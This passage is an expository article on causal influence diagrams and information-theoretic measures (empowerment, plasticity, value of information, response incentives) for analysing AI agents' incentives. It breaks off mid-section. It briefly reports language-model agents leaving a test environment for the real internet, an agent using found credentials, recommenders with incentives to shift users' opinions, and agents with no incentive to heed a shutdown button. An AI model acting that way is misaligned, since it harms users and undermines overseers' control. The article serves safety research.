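# Causal influence models of AI agents: how to tell when an agent affects its environment through its decisions

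## Causal models that contain a decision-maker

A causal influence model represents an agent and its surroundings as variables joined by arrows of cause and effect. The agent sets at least one variable, its decision, and at least one other variable, the utility, records how well the agent does. AI safety researchers use these models to work out how a system will affect its environment, the people around it and the process that rewards it, and whether those effects are accidents or serve the system's objective. The models combine two older tools. Structural causal models, associated mainly with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, define precisely what it means for one thing to change another. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to lay out hard choices.

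*Agent Incentives* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) gives the example of a system that chooses which posts a website's users see and is rewarded in training for clicks. The designers want it to show posts that match each user's interests, not to show polarising material to make users' clicks easier to predict. Suppose users' opinions drift once the system is running. The posts may cause the drift without the drift affecting clicks. The drift may instead bring in extra clicks, even though the system would have chosen the same posts if opinions could not change. Or the system may choose the posts because of their effect on opinions, and would otherwise choose different ones. The click logs could look the same in all three cases. The cases differ in what would have happened under conditions that never occurred, so the analysis needs a notation for such conditions.

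### Interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and an independent source of randomness. It is written as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$, where $V$ is the set of variables under study and $\mathcal{E}$ contains one source of randomness for each of them, representing whatever the modeller left out. For each variable $X$, $F$ contains a function $f^X$ that computes $X$ from its direct causes (its parents in the graph, written $\mathrm{Pa}^X$) and its own source $\mathcal{E}^X$. $P$ is the probability distribution over the sources. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly, so the values of the sources determine every variable, and one can compute the variables in order, parents before children.

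*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. This choice is $D$. The ground is icy, so the mouse's final position $X$ is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the other side with probability 0.25. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse lands on the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is $D \to X \to U$, with the ice as the source of randomness for $X$ and the cheese's location as the source for $U$.

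An intervention sets a variable from outside, written do(X = x), so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Formally, it swaps the function $f^X$ for the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions and the distribution $P$ alone. Under do(D = right) the mouse can reach the cheese in two ways. It keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$P(U=1 \mid do(D=\text{right})) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

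For do(D = left), the same reasoning gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so choosing right instead of left raises the mouse's chance of eating by 0.40. If somebody lifts the mouse onto the right-hand square, do(X = right), the chance is 0.9 whatever the mouse chose, because the intervention cuts the arrow from $D$ to $X$. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another function instead of a constant. For example, gritting the ice so that the mouse slips only one time in twenty would be a soft intervention on $X$, and would raise the chance of cheese after choosing right to 0.86.

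All this assumes that one can set a variable without directly affecting anything else. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), object that nobody can tell whether an action meets this condition without already knowing what causes what. Their example is a gift of stolen money. If the recipient does not care where the money came from, the gift directly affects only how wealthy that person feels. Most people would care, so the gift would also affect their happiness directly, as well as through wealth. The same problem arises for the recommender, since it is far from obvious how anybody could set a user's opinion without also directly affecting what the user clicks on. The objection has less force in software, where a programmer can often just overwrite the value.

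A counterfactual describes how a case that has already turned out one way would have turned out had some variable been different. To compute it, we hold the sources of randomness at whatever values the evidence allows, change the variable, and compute again. We write $U_d(\varepsilon)$ for the value of $U$ under do(D = d) when the sources have the values $\varepsilon$. Suppose the mouse chose left and went hungry. Either it kept its footing and the cheese was on the right, or it slipped and the cheese was on the left. In both cases, choosing right would have taken it to the cheese, so this mouse would certainly have eaten, even though a mouse that is about to choose right has only a 0.70 chance of eating.

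*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three layers, labelled seeing, doing and imagining. Whether hard braking will avoid an accident is a question about doing, and whether the braking was what prevented the accident is a question about imagining. The two kinds of question can have different answers, as with the bet on a fair coin in Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994). The chance of winning is one half whether the bet is on heads or tails, so an experimenter who compared the two bets over thousands of tosses would find no difference. Yet on every toss the other bet would have reversed the result, so winning depends on the choice even though the probability of winning does not.

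The recommender's posts affect clicks directly, because some posts are more clickable, and indirectly, through the user's opinion. The designers object only to the indirect route. A nested counterfactual isolates one route by giving a variable the value it would have had under some other intervention. If $O$ is the user's opinion, then $U_{O_d}$ stands for the clicks that the post actually shown would get if the user held the opinion they would have formed after seeing post $d$.

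Suppose an apolitical post leaves the user moderate and gets a click with probability 0.4. A political post polarises the user, who then clicks on it with probability 0.8, whereas a moderate user would click on it with probability 0.5. The political post's click probability is therefore 0.4 higher than the apolitical post's. If the user saw the political post but kept the opinion the apolitical post would have left them with, the click probability would be 0.5, so 0.3 of the advantage comes through the change of opinion and 0.1 does not. That 0.5 comes from the model, because no simple experiment on one user can show them the political post and leave them with the opinion of someone who hasn't seen it. The mouse's choice affects its utility only through its position, so for the mouse $U_{X_d}$ and $U_d$ are the same.

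### Dependence without influence

Often there is no chance to intervene and an analyst has only records. The arrows still determine which variables can carry information about which others, and the rule for reading this off is d-separation. A path is any run of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set $Z$ of observed variables blocks a path in either of these circumstances:

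- The path contains a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$, and $W$ is in $Z$.
- The path contains a collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$, and neither $W$ nor anything downstream of $W$ is in $Z$.

A path also counts as blocked if one of its endpoints is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, then $Z$ d-separates them, written $(X \perp Y \mid Z)$, and they are independent given $Z$ in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If a path stays open, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one fitting distribution, but not necessarily in all of them.

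The mouse's graph is a chain, so its position d-separates its choice from its utility. If an observer already knows where the mouse landed, learning what it chose adds no information about whether it ate. Adding the cheese's location as a separate variable $C$, with $X \to U \leftarrow C$, makes $U$ a collider. The mouse's position and the cheese's location are independent at first, but once an observer learns that the mouse ate, they can infer the cheese's location from the mouse's position.

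Forks can make recorded data misleading, because a common cause can make two things occur together even when neither affects the other. Heckerman and Shachter contrast two beliefs about why smoking and lung cancer occur together in the data. On one belief, smoking causes the cancer, so taking up smoking raises the risk. On the other, a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, so taking up smoking doesn't change the risk. The recommender can contain the same kind of fork. Suppose half the users hold strong political views, the system detects this and shows political posts only to those users, and the posts have no effect on anybody. The system's action is then perfectly correlated with the state of its users, but half of them would still have strong views if the system showed everyone political posts, or showed everyone apolitical ones.

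### Adding the decision and the utility

So far the mouse's choice has been a variable like the others, and a complete structural model would need a function for it. But the purpose of the model is to find out what the agent would do, and specifying that function in advance would assume the answer.

The solution is to leave the decision's function out of the model. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node: chance nodes (usually drawn as circles), decision nodes (squares) and utility nodes (diamonds). Utility nodes have no children. A structural causal influence model is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, $\mathcal{E}$ and $P$ are the sources of randomness and their distribution as before, and $F$ contains a function for every variable except the decision $D$. A policy $\pi$ supplies the missing function,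 which maps the parents of $D$ and a private source of randomness $\mathcal{E}^D$ to a value of $D$. Adding $\pi$ gives an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as above. An optimal policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected sum of the utilities.

If the mouse goes right with probability $r$, it gets cheese with probability 0.30 + 0.40$r$. The only optimal policy is therefore $r = 1$, and the 0.70 computed earlier is the highest probability of cheese that any policy can attain in this model. This follows from the decision problem alone, without any assumption about the mouse's brain. To predict the behaviour of a real mouse or network, we must also assume that learning has brought it close to the optimum.

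An arrow into the decision $D$ specifies what the agent can know when it decides, and so which policies are available to it, whereas an arrow into $X$ or $U$ describes how the world works. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in the tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, illustrate this with a model of rain, a sprinkler and the greenness of the grass. In the plain causal model, a table gives the probability that the sprinkler runs with and without rain. If an agent controls the sprinkler instead, the table is removed and the arrow from rain to sprinkler means that the agent knows whether it is raining, which it is free to ignore. Kenton and colleagues draw such arrows dotted for the same reason. If the mouse could see the cheese before choosing, the diagram would gain an arrow from $C$ to $D$. The functions in the rest of the model would stay the same, but the policy "go where the cheese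 is" would become available, and the attainable chance of eating would rise from 0.70 to 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues analyze only a single decision, but that decision may be the choice of a whole policy for a long sequence of steps. Their analysis also covers systems that make one prediction or one recommendation at a time. It does not cover several agents who respond to each other. For those, Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, give each agent its own decision and utility nodes. They point out that this works because a rule for making a decision has the same mathematical form as the probability table of a chance variable. Once every agent has a rule, no decision variables remain and the game is an ordinary probabilistic network.

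### Why the whole diagram has to be causal

Decision analysts originally used an arrow into a chance node to mean probabilistic dependence, not necessarily causation, which is often enough for choosing the best action. But in the coin bet, if the diagram omits the toss, the bettor's chance of winning is one half either way, so an influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win, even though the bet affects whether the bettor wins. Heckerman and Shachter fixed this by also requiring that the decisions cannot change a variable any further once its parents have their values. They called diagrams that meet this condition "causal influence diagrams". The term now refers to a stricter kind of diagram, because their condition constrains only the part of the diagram downstream of the decisions.

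In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues argue that the weaker condition gives wrong answers about control. They compare two diagrams that agree on every joint distribution that any policy could produce, and that both count as causal in the older sense. One has the arrow $X \to U$, which exists in the environment, and the other lacks it. For example, suppose a switch $D$ always opens a valve $X$, and a tank $U$ fills when the valve is open. One can redraw $D \to X \to U$ with separate arrows from the switch to the valve and from the switch to the tank, and the new diagram will still fit every record of the switch, valve and tank. But if someone shuts the valve directly while the switch is on, the tank will not fill. Only the first diagram predicts this, and only the first shows that the agent fills the tank by means of the valve.

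Their second pair of diagrams reverses an arrow upstream of the decision. Suppose an agent reads a barometer before setting out. If the arrow runs from weather to barometer, changing the weather changes the reading and so may change what the agent does. If it runs from barometer to weather, the probabilities can be the same, but changing the weather affects neither the barometer nor the agent.

Questions about information can be answered without knowing the causal structure. Whether it would help the agent to observe a variable before deciding depends only on probabilities, and the results of Everitt and colleagues on this point also hold for non-causal diagrams. All other questions require knowledge of the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is a burden, but reply that in a designed system much of the structure follows from the design. That seems right for the link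 between a click and a reward, but much less so for the link between a post and an opinion.

### From advice to prediction

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson date the influence diagram to the mid-1970s in their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). A follow-up, *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), puts its first use in 1973, in a study of conflicts in the Persian Gulf that aimed to value the information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency and had too many scenarios for a decision tree. In the 1990s Heckerman and Shachter tied the diagrams to causation, building on a form devised by Howard in which everything downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a "functional influence diagram", which Everitt and colleagues credit as the forerunner of the structural causal influence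 model. He also drew a model's parameters as nodes, as later work on adaptation does with its mechanism variables. Dawid (2014) calls an approach without the deterministic functions more straightforward, and his *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) judges the cleanest causal graph to be one with explicit nodes for interventions. The journal version of the work on games, by Koller and Milch (2003), made the multi-agent diagram a standard reference. In this earlier work, the person using the diagram was usually the decision-maker or an adviser. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the decision belongs to a machine learning system, the utility is its training objective, and the reader is a designer who wants to predict what training will produce.

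For the designer of the recommender, there are five ways to find out whether the system influences opinions through its choice of posts:

- Measure how much users' opinions depend on which posts the system shows.
- Read the system's incentives from the diagram, by looking for a route from posts through opinions to clicks.
- Test for intention, by working out whether the system would still choose the same posts if opinions were going to shift anyway.
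- Change the way posts affect opinions, let the system learn of the change, and see whether its policy adapts.
- Compare how well different goals, a shift in opinions among them, predict the posts that the system chooses.

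## Measuring whether actions change outcomes

The simplest way to measure an agent's influence on a variable is to measure how much the variable depends on the agent's actions, regardless of the agent's reasons for them. The stronger the dependence, the greater the influence. There are good reasons to use this measure alone. A user whose opinions shifted because of a recommender's posts is no better off if the shift was accidental. An engineer can measure the dependence by varying the actions and observing the outcome, without a theory of what the system is trying to achieve. More elaborate methods all require this dependence too, since no system can use posts to change opinions if opinions don't respond to posts.

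### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, turned this view into a number. They treat the link from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel, and work out how much information the agent could send through it. The mutual information between an action $A$ and a later state $S$ is the average number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

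$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and less for a biased one. Empowerment is the largest mutual information attainable over all ways of choosing actions, a quantity that information theorists call the capacity of the channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

For several steps, $A$ stands for the whole sequence of actions and $S$ for the state after the last of them.

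For the mouse on the ice, the later state is its position. If it chooses left and right equally often, it ends up on each side half the time, so its position has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know its choice, the only uncertainty left is whether it slipped, which is $H(0.25)$, or about 0.81 bits. The difference, about 0.19 bits, is the mouse's empowerment. No other way of choosing gives a larger difference, because a position with two possible values can't have more than 1 bit of entropy, and the chance of slipping leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty whatever the mouse chooses. Without ice, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it slips half the time, it is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses, so its empowerment is zero. If grit on the ice reduces slipping to one time in twenty, its empowerment is 0.71 bits. If it slips every time, it always lands on the side it did not choose,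 and its empowerment is still 1 bit, because empowerment measures how reliably the choice determines the position, whether or not the mouse ends up where it was trying to go.

The maximisation also makes empowerment a causal measure. Mutual information is symmetric, and a common cause can produce it. When the recommender merely matches its posts to the views users already hold, post and opinion share a full bit of information. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity instead requires complete control over the actions, and they imagine an agent with "free will", whose actions do not depend on the state of the world. If the recommender picked its posts without regard to the user, post and opinion would share no information, so its empowerment over opinions is zero.

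Klyubin and colleagues count influence only if the agent can perceive it. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it. That suited their goal of finding a universal utility function for evolving organisms, but it is much less suitable for safety, because a recommender with no sensor for opinions can still change them. The definition also works with other variables downstream of the action, so a designer can replace the sensor with the user's opinion or another outcome that matters. For the mouse, using the cheese instead of the position lowers the figure to 0.12 bits, because the cheese is not always on the same side.

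Averaging over situations can hide influence. In the bet on a fair coin, the capacity from bet to win is zero when averaged over how the coin lands, but 1 bit on any given toss. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on such measures, distinguishes "context-free" empowerment, which averages over the states of the environment before computing the capacity, from a context-dependent version, which computes it for each state. A context-free score of zero is therefore little reassurance if the agent might learn to see the coin.

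### Influence in a particular situation

A robot arm can move an object on a table only when the object is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, built a measure around this fact. They divide the state of the world into separate entities, such as the arm and the object, and define the agent's influence on entity $j$ in state $s$ as

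$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s)$$

where $S'_j$ is the state of that entity one step later. The agent is "in control" of the entity in state $s$ if the causal graph for that state has an arrow from the action to $S'_j$ under every policy that gives each action some chance.

They prove two propositions about when an experimenter can detect such control:

- When a policy sets the action, the arrow is present in state $s$ if and only if the entity's next state depends statistically on the action, given $s$.
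- If this dependence appears under any one policy, it appears under every policy that tries all the actions. If it is absent under one policy that tries all the actions, it is absent under every policy.

Dependence means that at least two actions lead to different distributions of outcomes, and any policy that tries both will reveal the difference. An experimenter can therefore test for control with random actions and apply the result to a policy that nobody has run yet. The size of the dependence, however, varies with the policy. The mutual information between a mouse's action and its position is only 0.07 bits if the mouse goes right nine times in ten, compared with 0.19 bits if it chooses evenly. Seitzer and colleagues use uniformly random actions, so their measure is a lower bound on one-step empowerment.

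The measure describes situations rather than individual actions. If the arm is next to the object and moves away, it still counts as influencing the object's position, because another action would have moved the object.

To estimate the measure, Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the object's next position, then compared its predictions across 64 random actions. In a simulated pick-and-place task, they scored how well the measure separated states with influence from states without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure scored 0.97, while a sensor for contact between arm and object scored 0.79. When they used the measure as the only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added the measure to the task reward as a bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster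 than with the same algorithm and no bonus. With all their improvements combined, the arm reached 95% success in 3,000 episodes.

These 2021 results are about learning speed in simulation, and they depend on conditions that a recommender would not meet. The method assumes that the agent observes the full state, so no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, and that someone has already divided the world into suitable variables. Even when these assumptions held, the networks sometimes failed to detect the link between actions and objects.

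### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

An agent that learns while it acts has to work out what its actions change, using a record of the past that includes those actions. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, explain the difficulty with a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to her evidence, since they only reflect what the model already implied. But if the source of the original data then produces new data that depend on her simulation, she needs the simulated data to interpret the new data, even though the simulated data still tell her nothing by themselves. Ortega and Braun solve this by treating the simulation as an intervention.

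The same reasoning gives a rule for acting in an unknown environment. The designer lists the possible environments $m$, with a suitable policy and a set of predictions for each. After each observation the agent updates its weight on each environment:

$$v_m \propto P(m) \prod_{\tau} P(o_\tau \mid m, \text{earlier observations}, do(\text{actions so far}))$$

The agent then draws an environment at random according to the weights and follows the matching policy. Ordinary Bayesian updating would also multiply each weight by the probability that the matching policy would have chosen the past actions. The rule leaves those factors out, so the agent learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

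Omitting this step can cause serious errors in sequence models, which predict the next item from the items so far and include today's language models. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a minimal case. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In those records, opening box 1 always goes with finding the prize, and so does opening box 2. Now the model has to choose without the expert's knowledge. It picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty:

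$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The expert's knowledge is a common cause of the choice and the prize, but it no longer affects the choice when the model chooses for itself. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion.

This error can compound over many rounds. In one experiment, an expert plays a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time. A model then imitates the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three published runs. In one of these, it pulled the same bad arm nineteen times and won only five of the twenty rounds. When it treated its choices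 as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs are too few to measure the effect, but its direction matches the mathematical prediction.

For language models, the hidden cause is whatever the human writers of the training text knew and the model cannot observe. Conditioning on a claim the model has generated raises the probability of situations in which an informed person would have written that claim. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps going back to cheeseburgers after the customer has twice explained that the menu is tacos. They expect the error to be negligible where the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew. Otherwise, they propose letting the model act and then training it on what the expert would have done at that point, which requires an available expert. Recorded demonstrations are generally not enough because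 they don't show what would have followed a different action, and Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem in 2021.

### Estimates for language-model agents

The capacity of a two-way choice is easy to compute, but an agent that browses the web has too many possible states to count. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) therefore estimates a related quantity, "effective empowerment", from transcripts. This is the mutual information between an action and a randomly chosen later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It is calculated under the agent's actual policy, without the maximisation used to compute capacity. The paper's method, EELMA, converts text into numerical vectors and learns to score possible later observations, once from the current observation alone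 and once from that observation and the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action provides about what follows.

The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values in two text games small enough to check directly, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94.

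Song and colleagues describe three cases where the measure fails to track capability. On the shopping site, the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices and not getting to the right page. On the forum site, one model scored high on the measure while failing its tasks, because 40% of its runs had left the test environment for the real internet. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest models scored highest, because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. On the forum site, though, the measure worked fairly well as a measure of influence, because it registered activity outside the test environment that the task score missed.

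Another experiment concerned moments when an agent gains access to more of its environment. In a modified shop-administration site, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Although nobody had labelled logging in as important, typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value is an artefact of the approximation.

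Some of the dependence may not be influence, because the agents chose their own actions. An agent with a goal in its prompt takes many actions to pursue it, so an early action can predict a later state only because the goal led to both. To separate influence from the effect of the goal, an experimenter would have to randomise the action, as Seitzer and colleagues' definition assumes.

The environment also influences the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this with "plasticity", the information that flows from an agent's observations into its later actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. They also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time has a fixed upper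 limit, so no agent can maximise both.

Abel and colleagues illustrate plasticity and empowerment with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse has the most to learn and no control. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing new from the light. They suggest that a system counts as an agent only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. The work is theoretical, and they leave methods for estimating plasticity to future research.

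### The mouse that tosses a coin

Suppose a second mouse on the ice has no interest in cheese and chooses its direction by tossing a coin. Both mice have an empowerment of 0.19 bits, because they are on the same ice and so have the same channel. Measuring each mouse under its own policy gives a worse result. The coin-tosser still scores 0.19 bits, but the cheese-seeker scores zero because it always goes right and its choice never varies.

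If the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses, plasticity distinguishes a mouse that always heads for the cheese from one that tosses a coin. The cheese-seeking mouse has a plasticity of 0.47 bits, the entropy of the cheese's location, while the coin-tosser has zero because it ignores what it sees. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a plasticity of 0.47 bits. These quantities measure only how strongly one thing depends on another, so they can't distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it.

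The best reply is that capacity is meant to describe what an agent in that position could do, not what it is doing. Retraining, a new prompt or a malicious user can quickly change a system's policy while its permissions and connections stay the same. Someone deciding whether to give an agent an administrator's password should care what any policy could do with it, and for that purpose the coin-tosser and the cheese-seeker should get the same score.

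In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give this reply some mathematical support. They study a person whose goal an AI assistant does not know, and prove that empowerment sets an upper limit on how much the person's path can reveal about the goal. It also limits how reliably the person can attain each of many different goals. Low empowerment is therefore a real restriction, whatever the person wants. High empowerment does not guarantee that the person can attain their goals, since all of it may concern outcomes irrelevant to any goal they might have. The paper also shows that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer to give them control over such irrelevant outcomes.

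If a political post always polarises a user and an apolitical post never does, the recommender's empowerment over that user's opinion is 1 bit, whether training rewards the system for clicks, for accuracy or for nothing at all. Its designers cannot reduce that to zero without taking away the choice of posts. They also need to know whether the training objective gives the system any reason to use this influence, which empowerment doesn't measure.

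## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

A recommender that can change its users' opinions has an incentive to do so only if those opinions also affect its reward. Designers can check this before training, using a method that Everitt and colleagues developed. The designer draws a causal influence diagram of the training task and assumes that training will find an optimal policy. Without any probabilities, the arrows then show which variables such a policy could gain from observing or controlling, which ones it would respond to, and which ones it could influence through its decision to gain utility. One diagram covers every model that the same training set-up might produce. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) count this as an advantage over evaluating trained models one at a time.

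### What the agent would benefit from knowing

A variable has value of information if observing it before deciding would raise the best attainable expected utility. Let $\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}$ be the model in which the agent observes $X$, let $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without that link, and let $\mathcal{V}^*$ be the highest expected utility that any policy attains in a model. Then

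$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D})$$

For the mouse on the ice, seeing the cheese is worth 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision because an agent can't observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's high school and gender. In this imaginary cohort, race affects which school people attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction:

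$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{prediction}$$

Two information links, from high school and from gender, run into the prediction.

Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. 90% of the first group attend school A, and 90% of the second attend school B. At school A 80% of pupils get good grades, and at school B 40% do. A predictor given the school predicts good grades for pupils at A and poor ones for pupils at B, and is right 70% of the time. Without the school, its best option is to predict good grades for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. The school's value of information is therefore 0.10, and gender's is zero.

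The graphical test for this uses d-separation. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

where $\mathbf{U}^D$ stands for the utility nodes downstream of the decision. In words, once we know the decision and everything else the agent observed, $X$ carries no further information about any utility that the decision can affect. Otherwise $X$ is requisite. A diagram allows a variable to have value of information if and only if the variable is requisite after we add a link from it to the decision.

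Gender fails this test. One path from gender to accuracy runs through the prediction, which is in the conditioning set and so blocks the path. Another path goes from gender to the prediction, back up the link to high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path at that point, but high school is also in the set and blocks it. High school passes the test because its path through education and grade stays open.

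An agent can ignore a nonrequisite observation $X$ because the true value of $X$ doesn't affect which decision is best. Any optimal policy would achieve the same expected utility if it were given the same fixed value of $X$ every time. For example, the university could tell an optimal predictor that every applicant is a woman, and its predictions would be just as accurate.

To prove the converse, we need to construct a decision problem in which a requisite observation $X$ improves the agent's expected utility. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes how. If $X$ is requisite, an open path connects it to some utility, and a directed path runs from the decision to the same utility. When the open path has no colliders, a coin toss sets a value that the path copies to both $X$ and the utility. The utility is 1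 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise, so the agent expects 1 with $X$ and 0.5 without it. When the path has colliders, several coins are tossed, and each collider records only whether two neighbouring coins agree. The agent sees these comparisons, and its decision has to match the last coin. $X$ gives it the first coin, from which it can work out the last. Without $X$, it knows which coins agree but not how any of them landed, so it has to guess.

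### What the agent would respond to

If the predictor were given race as well as high school, its accuracy would stay at 70%, because race helps to predict grades only through the school. Race therefore has no value of information here. But if an applicant had been of another race, they might well have attended the other school and received a different prediction. A separate concept describes this dependence of the prediction on race.

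A policy responds to $X$ if, for some intervention and some values $\varepsilon$ of the sources of randomness, the intervention changes the decision:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

$X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to an intervention on $X$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in their plain-language account of this work that the intervention comes after the agent has settled on its policy, so the agent can't change the policy in response.

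The graphical test starts by deleting the links from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the minimal reduction. A diagram allows a response incentive on $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. For the grade predictor, the reduction removes the link from gender and keeps the path race → high school → prediction, so a response incentive is possible on race but not on gender.

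The proof reuses the earlier arguments. Some optimal policy ignores all nonrequisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to the decision, intervening on $X$ cannot change that policy's decision. If there is a path, we can set up the coin game so that $X$ normally lets the message through to the agent, but an intervention on $X$ erases it. Every optimal policy must follow the message, so erasing it must change the decision in some cases.

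Response incentives have a direct connection to a standard definition of fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute $A$, such as race, if changing the attribute would not have changed the decision:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a)$$

This must hold for every decision $d$, every set of observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ and every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$ that can occur. Kusner and colleagues, who introduced the definition in 2017, showed that a decision can be unfair in this sense only if the attribute is upstream of it. Both race and gender are upstream of the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A badly trained predictor might treat men and women differently, but a predictor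 can be optimal without doing so. With the numbers above, every optimal predictor depends on race.

Everitt and colleagues propose fixing this by hiding the high school from the predictor, which cuts the path from race to the prediction. In our example, this lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%. It also gives race a value of information it lacked before. A predictor that could see race but not the school would predict good grades for the first group and poor ones for the second, and would be right 66% of the time. The fix therefore works only while the predictor can't infer race from its other inputs, and Everitt and colleagues warn that unanticipated correlations may let it do so.

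Some critics think counterfactual fairness is too strict, because an attribute may affect a decision through a factor that is a legitimate basis for it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues discuss a car insurer whose model uses home address, which race affects. They describe a more lenient test, under which a set-up encourages unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The original grade predictor would pass, because race adds no useful information once the school is known. Whether it should pass depends on whether a school is a fair basis for judging its pupils, which is not a question about causal structure.

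In AI safety, a response incentive is often desirable. Carey, Lee and Evans apply the test to corrective instructions from a human overseer. If the instruction can't reach the decision through any observation that is useful to the agent, some optimal policy ignores it. An agent may therefore have no incentive to respond to a shutdown button, even one it can see.

### What the agent would control

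A variable has value of control if being able to set it would raise the best attainable expected utility. Formally, let $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ be the model after a soft intervention that gives $X$ the function $g^X$. Then $X$ has value of control if the best choice of that function lets the agent earn more than it can in the original model:

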